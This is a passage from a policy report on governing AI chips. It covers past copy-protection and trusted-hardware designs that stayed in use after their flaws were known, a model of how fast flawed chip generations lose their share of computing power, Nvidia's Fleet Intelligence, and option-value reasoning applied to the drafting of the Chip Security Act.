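Both assumptions failed in 1999, when programmers extracted a key from a software player and published a program that could unscramble DVDs. Other researchers soon showed that the cipher itself was weak. The industry could have made new discs that rejected the exposed key, but lawful owners whose players relied on it would then have needed an update or replacement. Rejecting a few keys would also have achieved little once attackers could recover others.

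The industry waited for a new format, high-definition discs, to introduce a stronger system in 2006, seven years after CSS was broken. It never replaced CSS on DVDs because new DVDs had to work in old players and new players had to read old DVDs. Changing the scrambling system would have prevented one or the other.

The law also kept CSS useful to film companies after it had become a poor technical barrier. The US Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 restricted the distribution of tools for bypassing copy protection, and in 2000 a federal court stopped a website from distributing a program that bypassed CSS. Film companies could still use CSS to require manufacturers to sign licences and to sue people who sold copying tools. A regulator might similarly keep a defeated chip feature because removing it would weaken the rules that refer to it.

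High-bandwidth Digital Content Protection (HDCP), which Intel released in 2000, protects video on its way from a player to a screen. The licensing organisation gave each device its own set of secret keys, calculated from one master secret. The designers assumed that attackers would not collect keys from enough devices to work out the master secret.

Researchers warned in 2001, when few people owned equipment with HDCP copy protection, that keys from a few dozen devices could be enough to break it. The electronics industry still used it with HDMI, the video connection introduced in late 2002, and European manufacturers made it a requirement for their "HD ready" label in 2005. In 2010, HDCP's master secret appeared on the internet. Anyone who had it could create valid device keys, so blocking individual stolen keys would no longer work.

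HDCP 2.0, released in 2008, used standard, publicly studied ciphers, but it was not designed for ordinary HDMI cables. A version for HDMI followed in 2013, 12 years after the warning. Film companies could then restrict their most valuable 4K video to the new version, while older high-definition video still played on older screens. Some people who had bought early 4K televisions could not play protected 4K films on them.

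HDCP is closest to a third-degree error in Liebowitz and Margolis's sense, because the industry knew about the weakness before millions of people bought the equipment. The companies may have reasoned that a weak lock would still stop casual copying, and that most people who wanted to copy films had easier methods. If so, keeping the first version was a commercial compromise. A similar compromise would be harder to defend in a feature meant to resist a government.

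### What separated the cases

Each gap in the table starts at the first public evidence of a serious weakness, not at the first practical attack. This choice affects the length of the gaps. For example, starting at the 2010 leak would reduce HDCP's gap to three years.

| Design | Fixed | Weakness known | What followed | Years | Hardware already sold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clipper | 1993 | 1994 | Defunct by 1996, with no direct replacement | 2 | Mostly unused |
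| TPM 1.2 | 2003 | 2005 | Version 2.0 became the international standard in 2015 | 10 | Stayed in use beside version 2.0 |
| SGX on client processors | 2015 | 2017 | Intel dropped it from new Core processors in 2021 | 4 | Received some fixes, but not new keys in fuses |
| DVD scrambling | 1996 | 1999 | New disc formats used a stronger system from 2006 | 7 | DVDs and players kept the old system |
| HDCP 1 | 2000 | 2001 | A new version for HDMI arrived in 2013 | 12 | Could play older video but not all 4K video |

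The histories of TPM 1.2, DVD scrambling and HDCP support the claim that wrong design guesses stay in use after people know they are wrong. In each case, people got enough value from the products to keep using them. Clipper had few willing users, so its faults had little chance to persist.

Supporting new algorithms in earlier security hardware helped only when the systems around the hardware could use them, as Windows 8's reliance on SHA-1 shows. An AI chip's attestation format should therefore allow longer hashes and signatures than it needs at first, and the regulator should test that its own servers accept them.

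Changes to the TPM took longer because competitors had to agree on them, but no single company could withdraw the TPM the way Intel withdrew SGX. If a design depends on one vendor, we should therefore ask what that vendor has promised to support and for how long.

Compatibility was the greatest obstacle to fixing the video systems, but HDCP's eventual compromise could also work for chips. A regulator could require a better attestation format on newly licensed chips but keep accepting the old format from chips it had already approved. The old format would need an end date, or smugglers could keep using the chips with the weakest protection.

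The last difference is whether a working regime supported the design. Film companies had licences, contracts and courts, which helped them keep CSS in use after its cipher failed. Clipper had procedures for American police but no agreement with the governments of countries where exporters hoped to sell. Designers of AI chips should likewise expect rejection if they act before a regime exists. A mature regime could stop owners from abandoning a good feature, but designers should expect it to keep their mistakes in use too.

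A proposed chip feature will usually resemble several earlier cases, each in a different way. Like Clipper, an off-switch with unchangeable public keys would require foreign buyers to trust an authority they did not choose. If one leaked secret could unlock every chip, the off-switch would also share HDCP's problem, so Petrie's use of different keys for each batch is valuable. A location check in firmware is closer to SGX because it depends on continued support from one manufacturer.

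### Where the comparison is weak

Most of these products were for homes and offices, where people often keep computers and video players much longer than the three years O'Gara and colleagues assume for an AI accelerator, and keep film collections even longer. Fast replacement should therefore shorten some of the gaps for AI chips. But it would not have helped much with TPM 1.2. For the first ten of the 11 years before Microsoft's requirement, version 2.0 was not yet an international standard, so owners had no finished design to switch to.

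One person who copies a film can share it with everyone, so a single failure can defeat the purpose of copy protection. Defeating the controls on one AI chip usually achieves much less. The video cases may therefore make chip governance look harder than it is, unless a single leaked key or software flaw works on every chip. On the other hand, most people trying to copy films had far less money and expertise than a state trying to defeat chip controls would have.

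We can't estimate how often early designs fail from these cases, because they are a hand-picked sample of well-documented designs, and people are more likely to write about a broken security system than about one that engineers updated without trouble. A fairer estimate would track every security feature that manufacturers put into widely sold chips over some period, including those nobody attacked and those nobody used.

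## Estimate how fast new chip generations correct an early mistake

Old security designs stayed in use for years in home electronics, but companies are buying AI chips so quickly that most of the world's AI computing power is always fairly new. If that continues, a flawed governance feature could soon matter little once manufacturers fix it. How soon depends on how fast the stock of chips grows, how long a corrected chip takes to reach the market, and whether a small remainder of flawed chips can still do harm.

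### The case for improving a feature with each generation

In January 2024, CNAS proposed introducing chip governance in stages. Manufacturers would first send exported chips a firmware update that adds an early operating licence tied to the terms of the export licence. This would be an extra precaution for exports already planned to places where smuggling is likely. Next, manufacturers would make chips tamper-evident, which may be enough where inspectors can visit occasionally. Later generations would get stronger protection, moving towards tamper-proof chips that need fewer inspections. CNAS estimates that leading firms would need between 18 months and four years to develop the hardware security.

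CNAS wants the US government's cybersecurity agency to have outsiders test the chips as the features are developed, through red-teaming, in which experts try to break a feature, and bug bounties, which pay anyone who reports a flaw. CNAS suggests starting with a public prize for finding flaws in chips already on sale. As the features improved, the Commerce Department could allow exports to riskier destinations, so nobody would have to rely on an early version against a determined opponent.

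The proposal also separates installing security features from using them. CNAS says the features "need not be used immediately" once the most powerful chips have them. But waiting for a better design would leave every chip sold in the meantime without any security features.

### How quickly a flawed design loses its share

Suppose that the world's installed AI computing power grows by a factor of *g* each year, that every new chip has the flaw for *s* years, and that nobody retires any chips. When corrected chips arrive, the flawed ones provide this share of all computing power:

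1 − *g*<sup>−*s*</sup>

If every chip sold from then on is a corrected one, the share after *t* more years is:

(1 − *g*<sup>−*s*</sup>) × *g*<sup>−*t*</sup>

For example, if the world starts with 100 units of computing power and the total grows 2.5-fold a year, it will have 625 units after two years. The flawed chips provide 525 of these, or 84 per cent. Three years later the total is about 9,766 units, and the same 525 units make up 5 per cent of it.

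| Yearly growth (*g*) | Flawed share when the fix arrives, after two years | One year later | Three years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 (a slow market) | 41% | 31% | 19% |
| 2.3 (older estimate for Nvidia chips) | 81% | 35% | 7% |
| 2.5 (recent growth in sales) | 84% | 34% | 5% |
| 3.3 (average growth in the total since 2022) | 91% | 28% | 3% |

Faster growth makes the flawed share larger at first, because the flawed chips soon outweigh everything made before them, but it then makes the share fall faster.

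Epoch AI's older estimate was that the total computing power of Nvidia's chips had grown about 2.3-fold a year since 2019. Its newer figures cover all the major chip designers. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. The formula uses growth in the total, which has been faster, about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. But if sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, growth in the total will slow towards that rate, so 2.5 is the better guess for the next few years.

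Sales of Nvidia's H100 and its upgraded version, the H200, provide a rough check on the formula. Epoch AI's estimates imply that Nvidia sold about 2.1 million of them in the first two years, from mid-2022 to mid-2024. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* puts the computing power of the world's AI chips at the end of 2025 at more than 15 million H100s. If all 2.1 million chips had shared a flaw that Nvidia fixed in mid-2024, they would have provided at most 14 per cent of that computing power 18 months later. The formula gives 21 per cent for a growth rate of 2.5. The 14 per cent figure is lower partly because the total includes chips from Google, Amazon and others, which a flaw in Nvidia's design would not have affected.

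### When a corrected generation arrives

Nvidia has recently taken about two years to replace one architecture with the next. Epoch AI's sales table lists the first H100 sales in the third quarter of 2022 and the first sales of the B200, a Blackwell chip, in the fourth quarter of 2024. Nvidia has now started shipping the next generation, Rubin, but had recorded no Rubin sales by the end of July 2026. It also sells upgraded models between generations, such as the H200 and the B300. These might include small corrections, but a new architecture is probably a more realistic chance to redesign security circuits.

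The old generation also stays on sale for a while. In the quarter when Nvidia first sold B200s, it sold about 200,000 of them and about 680,000 H100s and H200s. Blackwell had largely displaced the older chips in new sales by the end of 2025. If Nvidia had fixed an H100 flaw only in Blackwell, it would therefore have kept shipping large numbers of chips with the flaw for up to a year after the fix.

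The next generation of chips may already be too far along in design to correct a mistake found in the current one. *Defying Moore*, an article on the economics of AI chips, puts the typical time from writing a chip's logic to testing the first working chips at about 18 months. If a company releases a new architecture every two years, its engineers have to start on the next chip's logic within about six months of the current one going on sale. If a customer reports a flaw a year after launch, the company can't fix it in the next generation without delaying that generation, so the fix may not arrive until four years after the flawed chip's launch. Petrie and Aarne cite claims that a major architectural change takes Nvidia about three years from design to release.

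In the formula, this delay raises *s* from two to four. With a growth rate of 2.5, the flawed share three years after the fix rises only from 5 to 6 per cent. But that point now comes seven years after the launch instead of five, when there is about seven times as much flawed computing power (3,806 units instead of 525). Manufacturers can avoid some of this delay by having outsiders attack prototypes before the design is final. They can also correct some flaws in firmware without waiting for new chips.

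Drawing on an Epoch AI analysis, Petrie and Aarne estimate that a chip generation stops being useful for the most advanced AI development 2.7 to 3.9 years after the next one launches. This fits the formula fairly well. If computing power grows 2.5 times a year, all the chips installed by the launch would provide 8 per cent of it after 2.7 years and 3 per cent after 3.9. Adding one to four years to design the change gives 3.7 to 7.9 years from when a manufacturer starts work. If work began in January 2027, the corrected chips would take over between late 2030 and late 2034.

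That may be too late for some purposes. Petrie and Aarne wanted their system ready by 2027 because companies plan to build enormous data centres between 2025 and 2030 and may still be developing AI on the same hardware afterwards.

### Why a small share can still matter

The flawed share shrinks because other chips join the total. The number of flawed chips stays the same until owners retire them.

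The share also falls more slowly if regulators count chips instead of computing power. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the performance of leading AI supercomputers grew about 2.5-fold a year, because the number of chips and the performance of each chip both grew 1.6-fold a year. If the number of chips worldwide grew 1.6-fold a year, a flaw that shipped for two years would affect 61 per cent of chips when the fix arrived and 15 per cent three years later. Computing power is the better measure for a rule on the largest training runs, but the number of chips matters more for location checks, because a smuggler can divert chips in any quantity.

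Old chips may also end up where enforcement is weakest, because when lawful owners upgrade, the highest bidders for their old chips may be buyers who can't legally get new ones. According to *The Open-Weight Paradox*, the US Justice Department broke up a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s between October 2024 and May 2025, just as Blackwell was reaching the market. At Epoch AI's estimated price of $25,000 for an H100, that is about 6,400 chips, less than 0.2 per cent of the 3.6 million H100s and H200s that Nvidia had sold by the end of 2024, but about three times as many chips as DeepSeek used to train V3.

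Old chips cost more to run than new ones, which gives owners a reason to retire them. By Epoch AI's figures, the A100 uses about 80 per cent more electricity than its successor, the H100, for the same amount of computation. This matters less to a buyer who can't get anything better. Retrofitted hardware could correct some of the old chips, but only if their owners allow it to be installed.

Old chips fall further behind the newest ones each year, even if they keep working. Whether that is enough depends on the regime's goal. If a government wants to keep a rival several years behind the leading developers, a fixed stock of flawed chips matters less each year. If it wants to deny someone a particular dangerous capability, a few thousand of those chips may always be enough to achieve it, however fast computing power grows elsewhere.

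### Flaws that nobody reports

A manufacturer can fix a flaw only after somebody finds and reports it. Cloud customers have good reason to report weaknesses in features that protect their data, but a smuggler who finds a way around a location check will keep quiet and use it. CNAS's bug bounties are meant to solve this problem. They should attract academics and security companies, but it will be hard to set them high enough to outbid a smuggler with a shipment worth tens of millions of dollars.

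Leaving a feature switched off makes this worse. Nobody has much reason to attack a feature that isn't restricting anyone, so years without a reported flaw would be weak evidence that it is secure. If a feature sat unused for four years while computing power grew 2.5-fold a year, and its first real test exposed a serious flaw, 97 per cent of the world's AI computing power would have that flaw. This doesn't rule out installing features early, but governments would have to pay for serious attacks on them while they are switched off.

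### Old and new chips in the same data centre

Large owners have several generations of chips at once. The cloud company Lambda, for example, runs both Blackwell chips and Hopper chips, the H100's generation. If a corrected chip exchanges data only with chips that can prove they have the corrected feature, the owner can no longer use old and new chips together and will probably object. If the new chip also accepts the old proof, someone who has broken the old feature can pass work through the older chips.

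An end date for the old proof, announced before the chips go on sale, would limit this risk. The problem may also be smaller for the largest training runs, since developers often use one type of chip for the whole run, as Meta did for Llama 3.

### If growth slows

The case for iteration depends heavily on sales continuing to grow. Quarterly sales grew roughly sixfold in 2023 and have grown about 2.5-fold a year since. Epoch AI sees some evidence of a further slowdown, but it is not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull between chip generations. Petrie and Aarne doubt the trend can continue past 2030, because AI chips would start to need a significant fraction of the world's electricity.

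A boom followed by a slowdown would be worse than the slow market in the table, which assumes that growth was already slow while the flawed chips were on sale. If computing power grows 2.5-fold a year for two years while every new chip has the flaw, and then only 1.3-fold a year once new chips are fixed, the flawed share falls from 84 per cent to 38 per cent in the three years after the fix. It takes about eight years to drop below 10 per cent, compared with a little over two years if the boom continues.

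Regulators could require owners to retire flawed chips, but owners would resist more strongly in a slow market because they would expect to use each chip for longer. Designers should therefore be most careful about the chips that companies will install just before growth slows, even though nobody can be sure when that will be.

### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

In December 2025, Nvidia announced monitoring software to help data-centre operators track their chips' power use, temperature and errors. The software was optional and could read data from the chips but not change their settings. Nvidia also said its chips contained no tracking hardware or kill switches. As Tom's Hardware pointed out, Nvidia therefore could not switch off smuggled chips even if the software revealed them.

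By May 2026, the software was generally available as Fleet Intelligence and included attestation. An Nvidia service checks each chip's signed report daily or whenever the operator asks.

Nvidia then began requiring some customers to use the software. In early November 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reported that cloud providers had to join a monitoring programme to qualify as official partners. On 30 November, Nvidia said it would require "neoclouds" (companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence. The software would let them verify the identity and location of their chips for audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security.

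Political pressure probably contributed. IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026) notes that the Commerce Department had announced new rules on remote access to chips two weeks earlier, and that Nvidia's chief executive was due to testify to a Senate committee three days later. Congress was also considering the Chip Security Act.

Fleet Intelligence is good evidence that software can adapt to a new regime quickly. It went from a maintenance tool to part of export enforcement in about a year, and it works on many chips that customers already own. But its reach is still small. Nvidia says the tool covers more than 100,000 chips, equal to about 3 per cent of the number of H100s and H200s sold by the end of 2024, and the share would be smaller if Blackwell chips were counted. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reports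 that Nvidia has given no start date for the requirement and no list of the chips it applies to.

The biggest change during the year was who has to use the software. Nvidia has not said that it made the software harder for a hostile owner to defeat. The monitoring program runs on the owner's server, so an owner could presumably delete it, and Nvidia would know only that the chips had stopped reporting. Voltgrid News cites an estimate from Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology that location checks based on signal timing are accurate to about 20 miles at best. These checks also can't show who is renting a chip remotely. Nvidia will continue to check chips at customers' sites.

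Fleet Intelligence can monitor Nvidia's older Hopper chips, but it offers attestation only for Blackwell and Rubin. This may be a product decision by Nvidia rather than a limit of the silicon, since the H100, a Hopper chip, can already attest to its firmware in other ways. A regulator that required attestation through Fleet Intelligence would have to exempt millions of older chips or wait for Nvidia to support them.

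We therefore learn little from Fleet Intelligence about how quickly Nvidia could correct a mistake in silicon. A better test would be to find a flaw in one generation's root of trust that Nvidia fixed in the next, and count how many flawed chips remained in use and where. Without such a test, designers might allow about a year for a software change like Fleet Intelligence, but they should plan on Petrie and Aarne's 3.7 to 7.9 years for a change in the chip's circuits.

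## Choose between committing, waiting and building in flexibility

A mistake in a chip's circuits may take most of a decade to correct, but a government that waits for a better design goes without the feature's benefits in the meantime. Economists have a method for comparing these losses, and the result depends mainly on what the government would learn by waiting and how much a later change would cost.

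### The value of keeping a choice open

In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher (1974) studied decisions that cannot be undone, such as developing wild land. Preserving the land has an extra benefit, now called option value, because a government can still develop it later, when it knows more about what each use is worth. Claude Henry published a similar analysis the same year.

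Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, expresses it as the difference between two averages. If *D* is the later benefit of developed land and *P* the later benefit of preserved land, then:

option value = average of max(*D*, *P*) − max(average *D*, average *P*)

Suppose development turns out to be worth either 100 or 0, with equal chances, and preservation is worth 40. A government that has to choose now will compare the averages and develop, for an expected benefit of 50. If it can wait until it knows the value of development, it will get 100 half the time and 40 the other half, an average of 70. The option value is the difference, 20. It is never negative, because a government can always ignore what it learns. Fisher admits to having ignored option value and used averages, like generations of other analysts.

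Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck applied similar reasoning to companies in their 1994 book on investment. Suppose a factory costs 1,000 and makes one widget a year forever. The widget sells for 100 this year, and from next year the price will be either 150 or 50, with equal probability. With a discount rate of 10 per cent, building now gives an expected profit of 100. A company that waits a year can see the new price and build only if it has risen, and that plan is worth 295 today. The company should therefore wait, even though it would expect to profit from building now.

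The OECD lists three conditions for this kind of option value: uncertainty, an irreversible cost and a chance to learn more. If the company would learn nothing more about prices by next year, waiting would only delay its profit.

### Collingridge's dilemma

In 1980, David Collingridge described why governments struggle to control new technologies. At first a technology is easy to change, but nobody knows enough about its harms to say what to change. By the time the harms are obvious, change has become "costly and slow". Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, repeats Collingridge's example of the car, which engineers could easily have redesigned in 1908, when nobody could foresee its effect on air quality.

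Collingridge's solution was to prefer decisions whose mistakes people can discover quickly and fix cheaply. Genus and Stirling's *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* lists the signs of an inflexible technology: long lead times, large units, heavy capital spending and dependence on specialised infrastructure. A feature in an AI chip's circuits shows most of these signs, but a location check in software shows few.

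The dilemma is not always severe. *Social Control of Technological Risks* reviews several decades of experience and finds that governments have often controlled new technologies well when the harm arose in a familiar way. They have had more trouble when the risk depended on how people and politicians responded to the technology. This suggests designers can be fairly confident about protecting a chip's keys, since engineers already understand how attackers steal them. They should be less confident about limiting links between chips, because the effect depends on how AI developers respond.

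### A two-period example

Suppose a government can require a chip feature now or wait one period, by which time it will know which design it needs. The example uses five quantities:

- *p* is the chance that today's design fits.
- *b*<sub>1</sub> is the benefit of having a design that fits in the first period.
- *b*<sub>2</sub> is the later benefit.
- *c* is the cost of building the feature.
- *L* is the cost of switching if today's design does not fit.

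If the government waits, it builds the right design and gets *b*<sub>2</sub> − *c*. If it commits now, it gets the later benefit at the same building cost, plus *b*<sub>1</sub> if the design fits or minus *L* if it doesn't. On average, this gives:

*p* × *b*<sub>1</sub> + *b*<sub>2</sub> − *c* − (1 − *p*) × *L*

Committing now is therefore better than waiting when:

*p* × *b*<sub>1</sub> > (1 − *p*) × *L*

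All the numbers are illustrative. If *p* is 0.5, *b*<sub>1</sub> is 20, *b*<sub>2</sub> is 80, *c* is 10 and *L* is 60, committing yields 50 and waiting yields 70. The government would need to be more than 75 per cent sure of the design for committing to be better than waiting. If *L* falls to 10, committing yields 75 and becomes the better choice, even though the government is no surer of the design.

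Much of the disagreement about improving features with each chip generation is therefore about *L*. Supporters of early action expect owners to replace their chips within a few years anyway, so a correction might add little cost. More cautious people also count the cost of changing standards, servers and laws. If *L* were more than 80, switching would cost more than the later benefit, so the government would be locked in to a design it knew was wrong, and committing would yield only 40.

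Now suppose engineers can make the design flexible for an extra 15, which reduces *L* to 10. The table compares this flexible design with a rigid one and with waiting.

| First-period benefit and rigid design's switching cost | Commit to rigid design | Wait | Commit to flexible design |
|---|---|---|---|
| *b*<sub>1</sub> = 20, *L* = 60 | 50 | 70 | 60 |
| *b*<sub>1</sub> = 20, *L* = 10 | 75 | 70 | 60 |
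| *b*<sub>1</sub> = 60, *L* = 60 | 70 | 70 | 80 |

Flexibility is most useful when the feature is needed urgently and a rigid design would be expensive to replace, but it wastes money if replacing that design would be cheap.

Croy's main objection to Collingridge is that flexibility costs money, and nobody can decide how much to buy without predicting how frequent and how serious mistakes will be. The example supports this objection, because the flexible design saves 50 only when the first design is wrong, so paying the extra 15 is worthwhile only if the chance of a mistake is above 30 per cent. But a rough prediction may be enough, since designers only need to know whether the chance is above or below that figure.

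### Waiting may teach nothing

The example assumes that a government that waits will find out which design it needs. If only use reveals a design's faults, the government will still be guessing in the second period, with the same 50 per cent chance of incurring *L*, and waiting will yield 40 at best. That is worse than committing to either the rigid design, which yields 50, or the flexible one, which yields 60.

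Learning is therefore worth 30 in the first case (70 − 40). But waiting also gives up an expected benefit of 10 in the first period, so its net advantage over committing to the rigid design is 20. *On option values in environmental and resource economics* (Traeger, 2014) distinguishes the value of learning from the net value of keeping the option open. A government deciding whether to wait needs the net value. Even if learning is imperfect, waiting is better than committing to the rigid design if it has more than a one-in-three chance of revealing the right design.

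Without deploying anything, a government will see whether other countries sign a treaty and whether developers start training leading models over slow links. It will learn much less about how smugglers would attack a location check before any chip has one.

Sometimes a company already has the information a government lacks. According to Newsroom America, Congressman Foster said that Nvidia gave a private assurance about chip tracking but never put it in writing. If he is right, a government could learn more by requiring a written answer than by waiting another year.

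### Waiting may mean arriving too late

The example also assumes that the later benefit is the same whether or not the government waits. But chips sold during the delay may never get the feature. If this reduces the later benefit from 80 to less than 60, committing to the rigid design becomes better than waiting, even with *L* at 60.

O'Gara and colleagues argue that research on chip features "cannot be purely reactive" because changes take so long to reach commercial production. Winter and Bullock (2026) point out in *Radical Optionality* that governments also need years to hire experts, set up secure testing and write flexible legal powers. If governments start only when the risks of AI are unmistakable, they will probably miss the best time to act. Rehman complains that very advanced AI may arrive before some of the deadlines in the Chip Security Act.

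But expecting advanced AI soon also makes a mistake more serious, because if only the next chip generation will matter, the one after it will come too late to correct the mistake. In the example, this both makes waiting more harmful and raises the effective value of *L*, so believing that time is short doesn't by itself justify committing to a rigid design. It is a better reason to choose features that a manufacturer can update.

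For smuggling, the harm from delay is easier to see. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* cites an estimate that smugglers took 140,000 chips, worth $5 billion to $7 billion, to China in 2024. A location check would not have stopped all of this smuggling, but even a modest reduction would give the check a high *b*<sub>1</sub>. The Action Fund also says that manufacturers could add the check through a software update, which would keep *L* low. Both are reasons to act early on location checks, but they have little bearing on features that need new circuits.

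### Flexibility can help attackers and later governments

A flexible design is valuable because someone can change its rules after sale, but this is also its main danger. An attacker who gains control of updates could change the rules on every chip at once, and a later government could use the same hardware for purposes that the chips' owners never accepted.

*Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024) proposes giving decision-makers as much flexibility as possible "without retooling the hardware". The possible rules include limits on the size of a training run, checks on which training data and methods a developer uses, compulsory safety tests and licences for large computations. An owner who accepts a chip that enforces a limit on training runs would therefore have hardware that could also enforce all the other rules.

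The memo also proposes that any successful tampering should permanently disable the chip, perhaps with nanothermite, a material that burns hot enough to destroy it. An attacker might cut the power to prevent this, so the memo suggests that losing power could itself trigger the destruction. That would make tampering harder, but a flat battery might then destroy a law-abiding owner's chip.

Nvidia's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* (2025) calls built-in controls that can disable a chip "a gift to hackers and hostile actors" and describes a hard-wired kill switch as a permanent flaw. Nvidia has a commercial interest in avoiding such controls, but it is right that a central control gives attackers a valuable target. Nvidia prefers optional software that the customer controls, which is safer for honest customers but does little against smugglers, who can turn it off.

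The fear of wider use is partly about who would be in charge. *The threat of on-chip AI hardware controls* notes that the United States could impose such controls on its own by making them a condition of export, which would give it ultimate control over AI development. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* rejects the charge that chip regulation would create a "global panopticon". It defends a plan in which the United States and China would both know where all the chips are, so that neither could break an agreement on AI. This argument is reasonable for location checks but weaker for a processor that can also assess what each chip is doing.

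Requiring several parties to approve each update would reduce both dangers but would also slow urgent repairs. In the example, the flexible design is better than the alternatives by only 10 when *b*<sub>1</sub> is 60. If the government expects the harm from attacks and wider use to exceed 10, it should not build the flexible design.

### An unused feature may still cost trust

If governments install a feature but leave it switched off, as CNAS would allow, it provides no benefit in the first period, so *b*<sub>1</sub> is zero. In the example, installing the flexible design and leaving it off yields 50, compared with 70 for waiting. Installing it early therefore makes sense only if waiting would reduce the later benefit by more than 20, and any loss of trust would raise that threshold.

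Foreign buyers may distrust a feature even if nobody turns it on. When Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over the H20, they cited US lawmakers' calls for tracking features and American experts' claims that the technology was mature, according to Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks*. Nvidia would have found it much harder to reassure its customers if the chips had contained an unused off-switch.

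The Semiconductor Industry Association's *SIA Statement on Chip Security Act* (2026) warns that rushing to require unproven features could damage trust in American chips worldwide. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund replies that the bill forbids kill switches and that a location check would not reveal what a chip is computing. These limits should reassure some buyers, but a foreign government may doubt that the law will stay the same or that the software does only what its maker says.

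*FlexHEG Interim Report 2024* (2024) proposes making the whole design open source so that every government can examine it and come to trust it. But an open design doesn't prove that a factory followed it, and the earlier flexHEG memo's proposal doesn't cover the security of the assembly chain. A rival government would probably want to inspect the finished chips as well.

### Fund research without choosing a design

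A government can also pay for research, prototypes and red-teaming without requiring any particular design. O'Gara and colleagues describe the aim as a set of tools that governments and developers can later "choose to use (or not use)". CNAS recommends that NIST fund work outside the chip companies, for example by paying university and commercial laboratories to develop tamper-proof enclosures. Chip companies could add the results to their products later.

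A trial is most useful when waiting alone would teach nothing. Suppose a trial costs 5 and the government learns the right design only if the trial succeeds. The trial is then better than committing to the rigid design if it is more than 50 per cent likely to succeed. Engineers might also learn from it how to make a flexible design for less than the extra 15, or find that the extra cost is higher than they thought.

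Winter and Bullock make a similar argument about AI policy as a whole. They want governments to avoid heavy regulation for now but spend almost without limit on information, expertise and legal powers they might need. They cite the US Audio Home Recording Act of 1992 as a warning against regulating too early, because personal computers soon made this law on home taping mostly obsolete. Their case for nearly unlimited spending depends on AI bringing changes as large as the Industrial Revolution, but a research programme on chip security would be worth considering even if the changes are smaller.

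Croy recommends trying a varied set of designs when little is known, including some that are easy to correct. For chips, this could mean testing a sealed processor, a licence in firmware and a location check that needs no new hardware.

Research can also become an excuse for delay. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) and other industry groups asked Congress to have NIST and industry experts evaluate the options before passing any new requirement. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund calls further study of location checks unnecessary, because working prototypes already run on Nvidia's H100 chips and Nvidia has said the software is technically feasible. A prototype can't show how well the checks would work against smugglers around the world, and another feasibility study probably wouldn't either.

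The case for more research is much stronger for the flexible processor. The flexHEG memo expressed hope that a concerted effort could produce convincing prototypes by the end of 2025, but in 2026 Ansari still rated guarantee processors as needing research. A government that required them now would be committing to an unfinished design.

### Compare the four courses

| Course | For | Against | Most suitable for |
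|---|---|---|---|
| Commit to a design now | Protection starts early, and use reveals faults | Mistakes may be expensive to correct | Secure chip identity; location checks in software |
| Wait | The regime and the workloads may become clearer | Chips without the feature keep going on sale | Fixed limits on links between chips |
| Build in flexibility | The same hardware can serve different rules | It costs more, and control of updates is dangerous | Operating licences, if the parties can agree on who approves updates |
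| Fund research without fixing a design | Governments can test several designs cheaply | Prototypes protect nobody, and opponents can use studies to delay | Tamper-proof enclosures; guarantee processors |

A government can commit to some features now and wait on others. CSIS reports that the draft Chip Security Act puts off more invasive measures, such as slowing chips down, until after a feasibility study and a review of how the first measures worked. Officials could therefore start checking locations before deciding whether chips should ever need a licence to run. But they would have to make sure that the location check did not require hardware or keys that only one kind of licence could use, because that would settle the licensing decision early.

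## Write the standard or the law so that it can be revised

When a government requires a feature, the wording of the requirement affects how long a mistake will last. The Chip Security Act, the US bill on detecting smuggled AI chips, is a useful example because its sponsors rewrote it several times. By 4 December 2026, congressional leaders had agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, but it was not yet law.

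### Four ways to keep a rule open to change

A design standard specifies how engineers build a feature, while a performance standard specifies what the feature must achieve. A design standard for location checks might require every exported chip to answer a signed message from a server in the same country once a day. A performance standard might instead require the exporter to have a 95 per cent chance of noticing within a month if an owner has replaced 5 per cent of the chips at a site with replicas.

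An exporter could meet this performance standard by sending messages to every chip, or by sending inspectors each month, without warning, to test 59 chips chosen at random (1 − 0.95<sup>59</sup> is just over 95 per cent). A performance standard prevents lock-in to one method because exporters could adopt a better one without waiting for a new rule. It doesn't help if the government has chosen the wrong result to require, for example because smugglers now rent chips over the internet instead of moving them.

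Performance is also harder to check. An official can easily see whether a chip answers a message, but nobody knows how many smuggled chips an exporter has missed. Officials could stage mock diversions and count how many the exporter reports. But if the exporter caught all 20 out of 20, they could conclude with 95 per cent confidence only that its true detection rate was at least 86 per cent. To demonstrate a rate of at least 95 per cent with the same confidence, it would have to catch 59 in a row. A practical compromise is to write the required result into the rule, publish a list of methods that officials already accept, and let companies propose others.

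A sunset clause ends a law on a fixed date unless the legislature renews it. Supporters have to win a vote to keep the law, whereas normally opponents have to win one to repeal it. This prevents a rule from outlasting its purpose, as the formal Clipper standard did by almost 20 years. However, a useful rule may lapse because legislators are busy, and a sunset clause can't remove circuits from chips that companies have already sold.

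A scheduled review makes officials examine a rule by a certain date. It prevents a known flaw from persisting through neglect only if some action must follow the review. If an agency only has to send a report to the legislature, it can describe the same flaw every year without fixing it.

Under delegated rule-making, the legislature sets the aim and an agency writes the details. This keeps technical choices out of the statute, where they are hardest to change. The Bureau of Industry and Security was able to drop its link-speed test after a year because the test was in an agency rule. But an agency can use this power to weaken a rule or extend it to new purposes, with less public debate than a new law would get.

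### How the Chip Security Act changed

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the act in May 2025, and a bipartisan group introduced a matching bill in the House. The House text, reproduced in AGORA's *Chip Security Act 2025* (2025), gave the Commerce Department 180 days after enactment to require location verification on advanced AI chips before export. The mechanism could be software, firmware, hardware or a physical security measure, so even this version did not prescribe one design.

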